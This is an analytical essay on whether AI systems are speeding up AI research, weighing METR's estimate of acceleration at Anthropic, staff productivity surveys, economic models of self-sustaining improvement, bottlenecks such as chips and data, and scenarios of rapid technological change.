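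In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. But Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and the share of work Claude leads doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If Claude did that 26 percent instantly and gave no help with the rest, the whole would be only 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. Any larger speedup has to come from help with the tasks that people still lead.

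Narrower tests show bigger gains. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's finding that Claude succeeded on 76 percent of the hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. On a test of making training code run faster, Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times the original speed in April 2026. These numbers are unaudited and came out days after Anthropic filed to go public. They are good evidence that the models became better programmers, but Anthropic's actual training runs have not become 52 times cheaper, presumably because its engineers had already made the obvious savings.

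### Why researchers misjudge their own speed

The largest figures come from asking staff how much AI speeds up their work. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees used emoji to vote on how much faster the best internal model made them, and the average was about 12 times. Cotra notes that this is surprisingly close to her figure of ten, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, so the match adds little support for her figure.

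People can be wrong even about whether AI is speeding them up or slowing them down. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI and some without. They thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had made them about 20 percent slower. The slowdown is out of date, because AI has improved enormously since and some of the developers were new to the tools. The 40-point gap between impression and measurement is still a reason to be cautious about people's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work.

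Even accurate reports of faster work may overstate how much AI speeds up research. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, asking separately how much faster they worked and how much more value they produced. The median answer was three times for speed and between 1.4 and two times for value, depending on how the value question was worded. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week. That is a huge gain in speed, but the project could have done without the dashboard, and the researcher would never have spent a week on it.

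Value is also hard to judge. METR examined the seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It could see public results from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the change. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the earlier trial, or they may have overcorrected. The survey is also not a random sample, since only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied.

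In a March 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported a median productivity gain of four times from AI. Taken literally, according to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, this would mean Anthropic was indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee work four times as fast without it, including in meetings and when thinking. Ryan Greenblatt thought this very unlikely. He had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15- to 1.3-fold this year, so METR's estimate is some evidence against his scepticism, though it doesn't support the survey's figure.

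Surveys can also make AI look less useful than it is. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report cited one as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because it had few respondents, coarse answer options and a poor framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR believes it found such a speedup at Anthropic eight months later. It still agreed with the report that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests.

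METR recommends running larger surveys, asking about value instead of speed, and questioning managers, who may have a more detached view of what their teams produce. Until companies do this, the figures of 12 and four are better evidence of how useful AI feels than of how fast research is going.

### What the outside trends add

Public measures of AI also show progress speeding up, but they are less useful for explaining why. Understanding AI reports that METR's time horizons grew from tasks that take a programmer about two seconds, for GPT-2, to tasks that take around three hours, for GPT-5. For years, horizons doubled about every seven months, which means they a little more than tripled each year. *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR revised its estimates for 2026, put the newer rate at about tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months.

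But the faster growth followed the arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. This could explain the faster growth even if AI systems did not speed up the research. The same post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training took up a sizeable share of the compute budget and could no longer expand so quickly. The measure is also becoming less useful. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most useful for AI research are getting harder to measure as they grow.

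The public ECI also began rising faster before AI could have helped much. Its slope roughly doubled in 2024, around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI, which publishes the index, notes that companies made several changes within the same few months, including more reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer. One of the four measures Epoch examined showed no acceleration. That test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies had not focused their new training on.

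This history suggests another explanation for METR's result. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's public scores show no such acceleration until late 2025, about a year later, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's acceleration. Anthropic may simply have gotten the same gains from reinforcement learning later.

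I find this objection the hardest to answer from public evidence. METR thinks other factors were important in late 2025, and its reasons for believing that AI then became the main cause are redacted. The staff's accounts of trying many more ideas support a role for AI. But they don't show that the faster pace would have faded without AI, which must be true if AI is responsible for 80 percent of it.

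Revenue growth can be misleading in a similar way. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found in spring 2026 that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. The total sped up largely because Anthropic, which had been growing tenfold a year, became a bigger part of it, while OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year. Progress at the frontier of AI can likewise accelerate because a faster-improving company takes the lead.

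### What would settle the matter

OpenAI's progress offers a way to test the two explanations. Its researchers have comparable AI agents, so if agents caused Anthropic's acceleration, OpenAI's trend should show a second break in addition to the one in 2024. If Anthropic was instead catching up on reinforcement learning, OpenAI should show no second break. This test needs OpenAI's internal scores as well as its public ones, because unreleased models mattered at Anthropic.

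A company could also measure algorithmic progress directly by training models with this year's methods and last year's, then comparing how much compute each needs to reach the same score. If AI has doubled overall progress, Cotra's reasoning implies that the compute saving should be growing about two and a half to three times as fast as it used to. The company could publish the compute ratio without revealing the methods. This would test the speed-up without relying on people's impressions of their own work, but it wouldn't show what caused it.

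An experiment is the natural way to test the cause, but METR has struggled to run new trials because developers no longer want to work without AI. Anthropic could withhold only its newest internal model from randomly chosen teams for a month or two. Reviewers who don't know which teams had the model could then judge the results, including whether the teams chose good experiments. Teams share code and ideas, which would blur the comparison, and a company in a race is unlikely to want to slow down half its staff. A second group of evaluators with METR's access would be cheaper. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could give such a group the unredacted report and show whether other people reading the same evidence also arrive at 80 percent.

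## Would the speed-up sustain itself?

Judging by the best published calculation, the speed-up would probably not sustain itself yet. Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September 2026 that AI's contribution to its own improvement was about 60 percent as strong as it would have to be for progress to keep accelerating by itself, and that this contribution was getting stronger. The estimate is so rough that the true figure could easily be above 100 percent. Growth to infinity looks much less likely, for reasons Ord set out in August, but progress could become extremely fast without it.

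The doubled pace that METR measured at Anthropic isn't enough to show whether the speed-up would sustain itself, because Anthropic was hiring people and buying chips at the same time. Acceleration is self-sustaining only if it would continue after the numbers of staff and chips stopped growing. Nobody is going to run that experiment, so researchers model it instead.

### How research produces ideas

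Most of the models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it is

*Ȧ* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency. If a new training method reaches the same ability with half the computing power, *A* doubles. *Ȧ* is the rate at which *A* rises, *L* is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

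The exponent λ measures crowding, which Jones called "stepping on toes". If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.5, they make only 1.4 times as much, because they duplicate each other's work and spend more time coordinating. The other exponent, β, measures "fishing out", the tendency of researchers to find the easy ideas first. Dividing both sides by *A* shows its effect on the percentage growth rate:

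*Ȧ* / *A* = δ × *L*^λ / *A*^β

If β is above zero, a fixed number of researchers makes slower and slower progress in percentage terms. If β is 1, for example, the growth rate of *A* halves every time *A* doubles. AI companies have avoided this slowdown so far by adding researchers and chips. Staff numbers at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, according to Epoch AI figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. In fields from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has also required an ever-larger research effort.

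### What changes when AI does the research

Suppose that AI takes over all of the research. Better algorithms then do something that they never did for human researchers, which is to enlarge the workforce. If each AI researcher needs half as much computing power to run, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Ord writes this as *L* = *CA*, where *C* is the computing power devoted to the research. Putting *CA* in place of *L* gives

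*Ȧ* = δ × (*CA*)^λ × *A*^(1 − β) = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(1 + λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent 1 + λ − β is above 1 and the growth rate rises as *A* rises, even with a fixed stock of chips. The extra AI labour from each improvement then more than makes up for the ideas that improvement used up. Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before.

The table shows two invented cases. Both have the same crowding (λ = 0.75) and a first doubling that takes 12 months. They differ only in how quickly ideas get harder to find.

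| Doubling of *A* | Mild fishing out (β = 0.25, exponent 1.5) | Severe fishing out (β = 1.25, exponent 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 17 months |
| Third | 6 months | 24 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 34 months |
| Fifth | 3 months | 48 months |
| Total for a 32-fold gain | 2.8 years | 11.2 years |

With mild fishing out, all the later doublings together take only about seven more months, and *A* goes to infinity 41 months after the start. With severe fishing out, *A* keeps growing forever, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. AI does all the research in both cases, so knowing that research is fully automated isn't enough to predict which will happen.

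Past growth rates give a rough idea of which case is closer to the truth. When efficiency improves at a steady percentage rate, growth in research effort must be exactly offsetting the effect of fishing out. The ratio of λ to β is then the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, with both measured on a logarithmic scale. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort have both been tripling every year. Both the ratio and the exponent are then exactly 1, so each doubling takes as long as the last. A small error in either direction would change the answer to whether the speed-up sustains itself.

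The equation accounts for extra copies of an AI but not for making the AI cleverer. Ord points out that it therefore describes an explosion of efficiency or labour, not of intelligence, and suggests treating it as something like a lower bound. But it also assumes that AI researchers never have to wait for chips to run their experiments, which makes it too optimistic.

### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

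Cunningham and colleagues address the missing intelligence by tracking AI capability separately from algorithmic efficiency. Their model uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1 percent change in another, if everything else stays the same.

In their basic model, better algorithms affect the pace of discovery in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, which is the effect Jones described, and they make AI more capable, so that it finds more improvements. The strength of each feedback loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Acceleration sustains itself if the strengths of all the loops add up to more than one.

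For example, suppose that a 1 percent gain in efficiency directly raises the pace of discovery by 0.4 percent. Suppose it also makes AI 1 percent more capable, which raises the pace by another 0.5 percent. The total is 0.4 + (1 × 0.5) = 0.9, so discovery speeds up, but by less than efficiency does, and the percentage growth rate of efficiency falls. If the extra capability added 0.7 percent instead of 0.5, the total would be 1.1 and that rate would rise. Ord's exponent is a special case of this sum, with 1 − β for the direct loop and λ for the loop through AI labour.

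Money can add further loops. A company with a better model earns more and can buy more chips and data to build a still better model. The condition for a self-sustaining speed-up is more complicated when several quantities build up at once, but the strengths of the channels still add. Income from customers could therefore sustain a loop that would fall slightly short by itself. Cunningham and colleagues leave these loops out of their calibration, partly because they work more slowly. AI companies also get most of their budgets from investors, whose willingness to pay depends on more than the quality of the last model.

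### 15 percent needed, 9 percent estimated

In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, the speed-up sustains itself if the product of three numbers exceeds one. The first is the return to research, the ratio of λ to β from above, which they put at 1. The second is the response of capability to better algorithms, which they put at 6.5, meaning that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises by about 6.5 points when efficiency grows 2.7-fold. The third is the increase in research effort from each extra ECI point. They have almost no direct evidence for this number, so they calculate how large it would have to be. Since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about one, each extra point would have to raise research effort by at least about 15 percent.

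Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15 percent more productive.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when nobody had shown conclusively that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by then Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. That works out to about 9 percent per point, compounded, which is well short of 15 percent.

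Nine percent is more likely to be too high than too low for that period. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Kwa inferred from Anthropic's code that coding agents had made its researchers more than twice as productive, and an exactly twofold gain would give about 4 percent a point. The survey also asked about people's productivity, whereas the condition concerns the whole research effort, including chips, which AI doesn't multiply. If labour counts for half of that effort, a fourfold gain in labour only doubles the whole effort, which also gives about 4 percent a point.

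The 15 percent is at least as uncertain, mainly because estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. This table recalculates the threshold for each estimate the paper lists, keeping its assumption that research effort triples every year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (initial training, small models) | 0.4 | 42% |
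| 2.5-fold (initial training, largest models) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold (used in the calibration) | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of training) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all stages, a 2026 estimate) | 2.1 | 7% |

If the tenfold estimate is right, 9 percent a point would already have been enough. The threshold could also be higher than the table suggests, because research effort may have been growing much faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power spent on running coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. The calculation is still useful because it shows which numbers matter and which only the companies can supply. It also implies a much smaller gap than Naam's estimate, which was that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger.

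### Whether METR's evidence changes the answer

The calibration came out seven weeks before METR's assessment and relied on the productivity Anthropic's staff had reported in the spring. By October the staff were reporting an uplift of about 12 times, and Cotra thought an uplift of about ten times would be needed to explain the doubled pace.

A tenfold uplift spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 would be about 15 percent a point, right at the threshold. Anthropic's best models in October were newer than Opus 4.8, so the average over the whole period was probably lower. But the uplift from the most recent points matters more than the average. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the help from each extra point to keep growing.

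The staff reports imply that uplift tripled between March and October. At 15 percent a point, tripling takes about eight points. By this measure, the loop had passed the threshold if Anthropic's best internal model improved by fewer than eight points over those months, or fewer than four if labour is only half of research effort. Anthropic knows how many points its models gained, so it could do this calculation, but the result would be only as reliable as the staff reports.

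METR's evidence should therefore raise the probability that the loop is near or above the threshold, but it doesn't show that the loop has reached it. According to Lorica, METR saw nothing obvious that would stop progress from speeding up further in the coming year. This evidence is important because METR saw internal data that no outside economist has seen, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks. Cotra goes furthest, arguing that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether the acceleration compounds is much the same question as whether the speed-up sustains itself.

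Even a reliable measurement above 15 percent would describe only the present. AI will probably help with some parts of training more than others, and this can produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose that two steps of training each use half the computing power, and AI cuts the amount one of them needs by a factor of 100. The whole process still needs just over half as much computing power as before, and improving that step further saves almost nothing. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

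Ord makes a more general version of this point. Whether growth explodes depends on how returns behave at all higher levels, so measurements over a limited range can't confirm or rule out an explosion unless we assume a particular formula. He would still treat a measured value above the threshold as evidence for an explosion. He also warns that growth is extremely sensitive to small differences near the threshold, while measurements of AI capability are rough. The estimates of 9 and 15 percent are an example.

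### Why growth to infinity needs vanishing generation times

In the Jones equation, any exponent above 1 sends *A* to infinity at a definite date. Ord shows that this depends on treating improvement as continuous, as if each tiny gain immediately helped to produce the next. Real improvements arrive in steps, because a person or an AI must design, train and deploy a new model before it can help build its successor. Ord calls the length of each cycle the *generation time*.

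The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a simple example in 1985. Suppose that AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and that the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, and at the end of the fourth year the computers are infinitely fast.

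If the minimum generation time is three months, perhaps because a factory can't make a new chip any faster, the first four doublings take two years, one year, six months and three months, and every later doubling takes three months. After four years the computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. From then on their speed rises 16-fold a year but never becomes infinite.

Ord proves a general theorem about this. If *T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃ and so on are the generation times, capability reaches infinity at a finite date only if both of these conditions hold:

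- The sum *T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … is finite, so that infinitely many generations fit into a limited time.
- The gains from all the generations add up to infinity.

Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. The gains don't have to grow from one generation to the next, and they can even shrink, as long as they don't shrink too fast. But if each generation takes at least a day, no gain per generation, however large, is enough to reach infinity in a finite time.

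The generation times also have to shrink quickly enough. If they are 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, they approach zero, but their sum grows without limit, so infinitely many generations can't fit into a finite time. The first 83 take five years. Halving the time at each step, as in Solomonoff's example, is fast enough.

This makes infinite growth very hard. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, and improving the way a company trains its models takes months. An AI can take only seconds to rewrite the software that manages its own work, but Ord expects such improvements to run out quickly while the underlying model stays the same. Each of these times might shrink a lot but probably has a minimum above zero. Few people in the field expected literally infinite growth, so the theorem mostly changes what the end of an explosion might look like.

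Growth can still be faster than exponential. Exponential growth multiplies capability by the same factor in every period, so growth is faster than exponential if that factor keeps rising. Suppose that a new generation arrives every six months and each one squares the capability of the last, going from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 in two years. Capability would eventually exceed any exponential, even though the generation time never shrinks and capability is finite on every date. Ord gives a milder example, in which some measure of intelligence grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the month after that. The measure stays finite on every date here too, but if the pattern continued it would rise about 310-fold in a year.

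Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might go through several phases. Progress would start as an exponential at the pace of human research, then become faster than exponential as AI takes over and generation times fall. Once generation times reach their minimum, progress would settle into a new, much steeper exponential, and finally level off at some limit, which could be set by hardware, algorithms or data. Nobody knows how high that limit is. Even without an explosion, a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year, so a very disruptive scenario doesn't require self-sustaining acceleration.

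Some measures can reach infinity after only a small improvement. An AI that makes one mistake in every 1,000 tasks completes 1,000 tasks per mistake. If it stops making mistakes, that number becomes infinite, although its success rate has only risen from 99.9 percent to 100. METR's time horizons behave somewhat like this. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of tasks tested, but the AI might still be bad at learning new skills or having original ideas.

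### What could hold the loop back

**Chips for experiments.** AI researchers still need chips to test their ideas. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10 percent of its research computing power for the final training of models, and nearly all the rest for experiments and other runs that never reached a product. If labour and experiment chips matter equally and the number of chips is fixed, extra AI labour helps less, and λ/2 replaces λ in Ord's exponent. With mild fishing out, the exponent falls from 1.5 to 1.125. Doubling times still shrink, but only from 12 months to 11 and then to ten, and the date of infinity moves from about three and a half years away to 12. In the borderline case, where λ equals β, the percentage growth rate falls over time instead of holding steady.

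If labour and chips can't replace each other at all, the limit is even stricter, because extra researchers add nothing without more chips. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well one substitutes for the other from changes in their relative prices, but got inconclusive results, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Better algorithms might also let experiments use less computing power, unless the important ones have to be about as large as the models they are meant to improve. The biggest gap in the evidence is probably how well labour and chips substitute for each other. To measure this, Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and computing power, or at least asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice as many researchers, twice as many chips, or both.

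In practice, companies keep buying chips. Cunningham and colleagues use an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI chip capacity was growing 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) gives a slower rate for newly sold chips, about 2.5-fold a year. Local opposition also stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Capacity is still growing very fast, so a shortage of experiment chips may slow the loop without stopping it.

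**Chips for training.** Better algorithms may also be of little use without larger training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that better algorithms for initial training raised efficiency about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the most extreme version of this dependence with a formula in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising *A* from 10 to 20 adds nothing until the company gets more chips.

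The same finding may reflect companies' incentives. Companies had more chips every year, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that work well at large scale and little reason to look for others. An AI with a fixed number of chips would have the opposite incentive and might find methods that suit smaller runs, as university laboratories sometimes do. Nobody has tried this at any serious scale with AIs doing the research, so the historical pattern is only modest evidence of a real barrier.

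**Data.** Researchers disagree about whether data will be a constraint. Beren Millidge argues that most apparent progress in algorithms comes from better data, such as better-filtered text from the internet. Anson Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that most algorithmic progress lets models get more out of the data they have, which would make a shortage less likely. Companies can seemingly make the gain from filtering only once, but much of the newer training uses automatically scored practice tasks, which AI can help write. Data is therefore less likely to limit AI's progress in coding and mathematics than in work where nobody can score the answer quickly. That difference matters more for AI's effect on the wider world than for the speed-up itself.

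**Judgement.** If humans still have to choose the experiments, each addition of AI labour will achieve less. The evidence on whether AI can choose them well is mixed. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on decisions in AI research, and Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. But the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested, which ran their experiments without help, wrote papers that reviewers rejected, largely because of poor choices about what to test. One explanation is that picking the better of two options is much easier than running a project for six days, during which early mistakes accumulate.

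METR found a similar limit on a narrower task, speeding up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. Human contributors needed about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1 percent of extra speed. AI agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars on a run. Cunningham and colleagues compare an agent to someone picking apples, who quickly takes all the fruit within reach and can't get more by searching longer. A more capable model would find more improvements, so whether the speed-up sustains itself depends on how many more each generation can find.

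A system can also get better at tasks without getting better at making improvements. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI agents, describes systems that keep producing better agents while the method that produces them stays the same. It also cites experiments in which models made their answers worse when they tried to correct them without outside feedback. If errors of this kind build up from one generation to the next, the loop could be much weaker than benchmark scores suggest. Most of this work concerns research prototypes, not the agents inside leading companies, so it is better evidence of how a loop can fail than of how likely Anthropic's is to fail.

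Of these four constraints, the shortage of experiment chips seems the hardest to overcome, because smarter AI alone can't produce more hardware. Judgement is the constraint most likely to have changed since the evidence was gathered. None of the four has visibly stopped progress at Anthropic so far, but the acceleration there began only about a year ago, and the number of chips has grown throughout.

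### What AI researchers think

Field and colleagues published interviews with 25 AI researchers in March 2026. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

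Sixteen of the researchers interviewed expressed some scepticism about explosive growth on technical grounds. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them argued that AI can easily produce plenty of ideas but will struggle to tell which ones are good.

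Most of those at the leading companies saw a fairly clear path to automated research through steady improvement. Academics were more divided, and several thought it would require a conceptual breakthrough. Some company researchers said they had seen earlier objections proved wrong. Others pointed out that believers are more likely to join these companies, and that companies that depend on investors have reasons to exaggerate. Academics have biases too. One PhD student said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being seen as "a bit of a crackpot".

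The interviews show why researchers disagree better than they show how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, did not choose them at random, and found ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations. They also told participants that an intelligence explosion meant exponential growth that no longer needs human intervention. In the Jones model, exponential growth with fixed inputs is the borderline case, in which progress doesn't accelerate. Participants who agreed that an explosion was possible may therefore have had in mind something much milder than growth to infinity.

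In a METR pilot study from the same summer, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that effective compute, which combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster gave 8 percent. A little over a year later, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. The 8 percent forecast now looks too low, although METR's estimate covers only one company and uses a different scale, so it doesn't refute the forecasts.

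The interviews, from August and September 2025, are also more than a year old. When Field and colleagues asked what would change people's minds, the most common answers involved coding, and one company researcher was waiting for AI to handle tasks that take a person 40 hours. By April 2026, Mythos Preview could beat people given 40 hours on certain optimisation problems, though the leading models still solved few of Anthropic's and OpenAI's complex debugging problems. People who doubted that AI would become a good enough engineer should have changed their minds by now, but those who doubted that it could recognise an important new idea have had less reason to, because it often takes years to find out whether an idea is important.

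## Would self-improving AI transform the wider world?

Self-improving AI may or may not transform the wider world, and AI could also transform it without improving itself. A self-sustaining speed-up inside AI companies would spread only if the abilities that help AI research also help with other work.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues describe a feedback loop driven only by narrow capabilities, which help AI find better algorithms. The broad capabilities that most other work needs don't contribute to it. For example, a model that writes faster training code speeds up the search for the next model, but one that is better at calming a frightened patient does not.

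The condition for broad capabilities to accelerate has one more term than the condition for algorithms. Let *E* be the total strength of the feedback loops, so that algorithms accelerate by themselves if *E* is above 1. The pass-through is how much broad capabilities rise when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 percent, and *s* is the percentage change in the pass-through itself. Broad capabilities accelerate only if

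*E* + *s* > 1

Suppose *E* is 1.2 and *s* is −0.3. Each time efficiency doubles, its growth rate rises by 15 percent, but the pass-through falls by 19 percent. Since 1.15 × 0.81 is about 0.93, broad capabilities grow 7 percent more slowly after every doubling, even though AI research is speeding up.

The pass-through might fall for lack of data. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, so AI could become better than any human at improving algorithms without becoming much better at practical work that has little training data. Rapid progress would probably extend to some fields beyond AI research. Cunningham and colleagues expect it first on tasks with easily checked answers, including software, games and mathematics. They can imagine AI solving old mathematical puzzles and finding new materials while progress in messier fields stays slow.

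But narrow progress could lead to broad progress. An AI that only pursues higher benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while people use it. An AI using that algorithm could learn a job by doing it, as a new employee does, and the shortage of training data would matter much less. Such a discovery would probably matter more to the rest of the economy than a faster rise in benchmark scores.

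### Transformation without self-improvement

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, describe four routes from AGI to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI more capable than large organisations of people:

- **Scaling:** companies give AGI more computing power.
- **New paradigms:** researchers find a different way of building AI.
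- **Collectives:** large numbers of AI agents achieve together what none could alone.
- **Recursive improvement:** AI makes better AI.

Several of these could happen at once. The first three don't require AI to do its own research, so they could still happen if self-improvement stalled. But all four begin with AGI, so they don't help predict when AGI will arrive.

The case for scaling starts from three trends. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, investment in AI hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. Together, these trends increase effective computing power about elevenfold a year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to ten. At that rate, it would grow ten-billion-fold in a decade, so for each copy of an AI that companies can run today, they could run ten billion, more than the number of people alive. The argument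 is weakest on investment, because ten years of 2.5-fold growth would multiply it about 9,500-fold, which the world economy could not pay for.

Genewein and colleagues therefore also calculate what would happen if investment stopped growing. Better hardware and algorithms would still cut the cost of a given AI job by at least three-quarters every year. A job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They call the result "cognitive industrialization", because mental work that AI can do today only at great expense could become a cheap commodity, even if the best AI never improved.

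Genewein and colleagues' examples of what would become cheap include producing mathematical proofs, translating a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks, and finding and fixing nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux. Apart from a search for new uses of existing drugs, nearly all their examples involve mathematics or computing. A lower price helps most where AI is already good enough but too expensive. If AI can't yet run a construction site, making it a million times cheaper won't change that. They also acknowledge that tasks that still need people would become bottlenecks, and that much useful work might require larger, more expensive models. Cheap AI at today's level is therefore a good reason to expect large changes in office work, but a weaker reason to expect a change as big as the industrial revolution.

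### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI systems doing research could bring a century of technological progress in ten years. To illustrate this, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. At that pace, the first atomic bomb test would come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and people would walk on the moon in mid-1929.

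MacAskill and Moorhouse compare two growth rates. Human research effort grows about 4 percent a year. The research effort that AI could supply grows about 25-fold a year, because each year companies have 2.5 times as many chips for running AI and can run ten times as many copies on each chip. That is an increase of 2,400 percent, or 600 times the human rate. The difference matters little while AI can do only a small part of research. But once AI systems together can do as much research as all human researchers, total research effort would start to grow at nearly the AI rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI is likely to reach that point within two decades.

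They calculate that a century of progress in a decade would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade. A rough check gives a similar number. At 4 percent a year, human research effort would grow about 50-fold in a century, and that growth keeps progress going as ideas get harder to find. Doing the research from the end of that century ten times as fast would take ten times as much effort, or about 500 times today's.

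In their conservative case, training runs stop growing, and AI research effort grows only fivefold a year once it matches human effort. That is still a ten-million-fold increase over a decade, which their simple model converts into more than 300 years of progress. In the aggressive case, AI research effort grows 25-fold a year, or about a hundred-trillion-fold over the decade.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give a self-sustaining software loop only roughly even odds. Their conservative case doesn't include one, and their main conclusion doesn't depend on it. That conclusion does depend on AI being able to replace human researchers throughout science. AI that was superhuman at improving algorithms but mediocre at biology would not be enough.

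### Experiments, factories and energy

Research takes laboratories and time as well as thought. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could simulate some experiments, get more out of old data and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work designing the most informative trials. To allow for the remaining delays, they raise the growth in research effort that a century of progress would need from a rounded 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. Their conservative case exceeds this by a factor of 1,000. (A later passage gives that case as ten billion-fold instead of ten million-fold, but either figure is large enough.)

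Whether a tenfold allowance is enough depends on how well thinking can replace physical work. Suppose the two combine in a Cobb–Douglas function, as labour and chips did in Cotra's calculation, and that the supply of laboratories and equipment never grows. If thinking and physical inputs have equal weight, a 600-fold increase in overall effort requires 600², or 360,000, times as much thinking, which the conservative case easily supplies. If thinking has a weight of only one-third, the same increase requires 600³, or 216 million, times as much, far more than the conservative case supplies. If thinking can't replace experiments at all, no amount of extra thinking is enough. The tenfold allowance amounts to giving thinking a weight of about three-quarters. That may be reasonable for software but looks optimistic for medicine, although the supply of laboratories would also grow.

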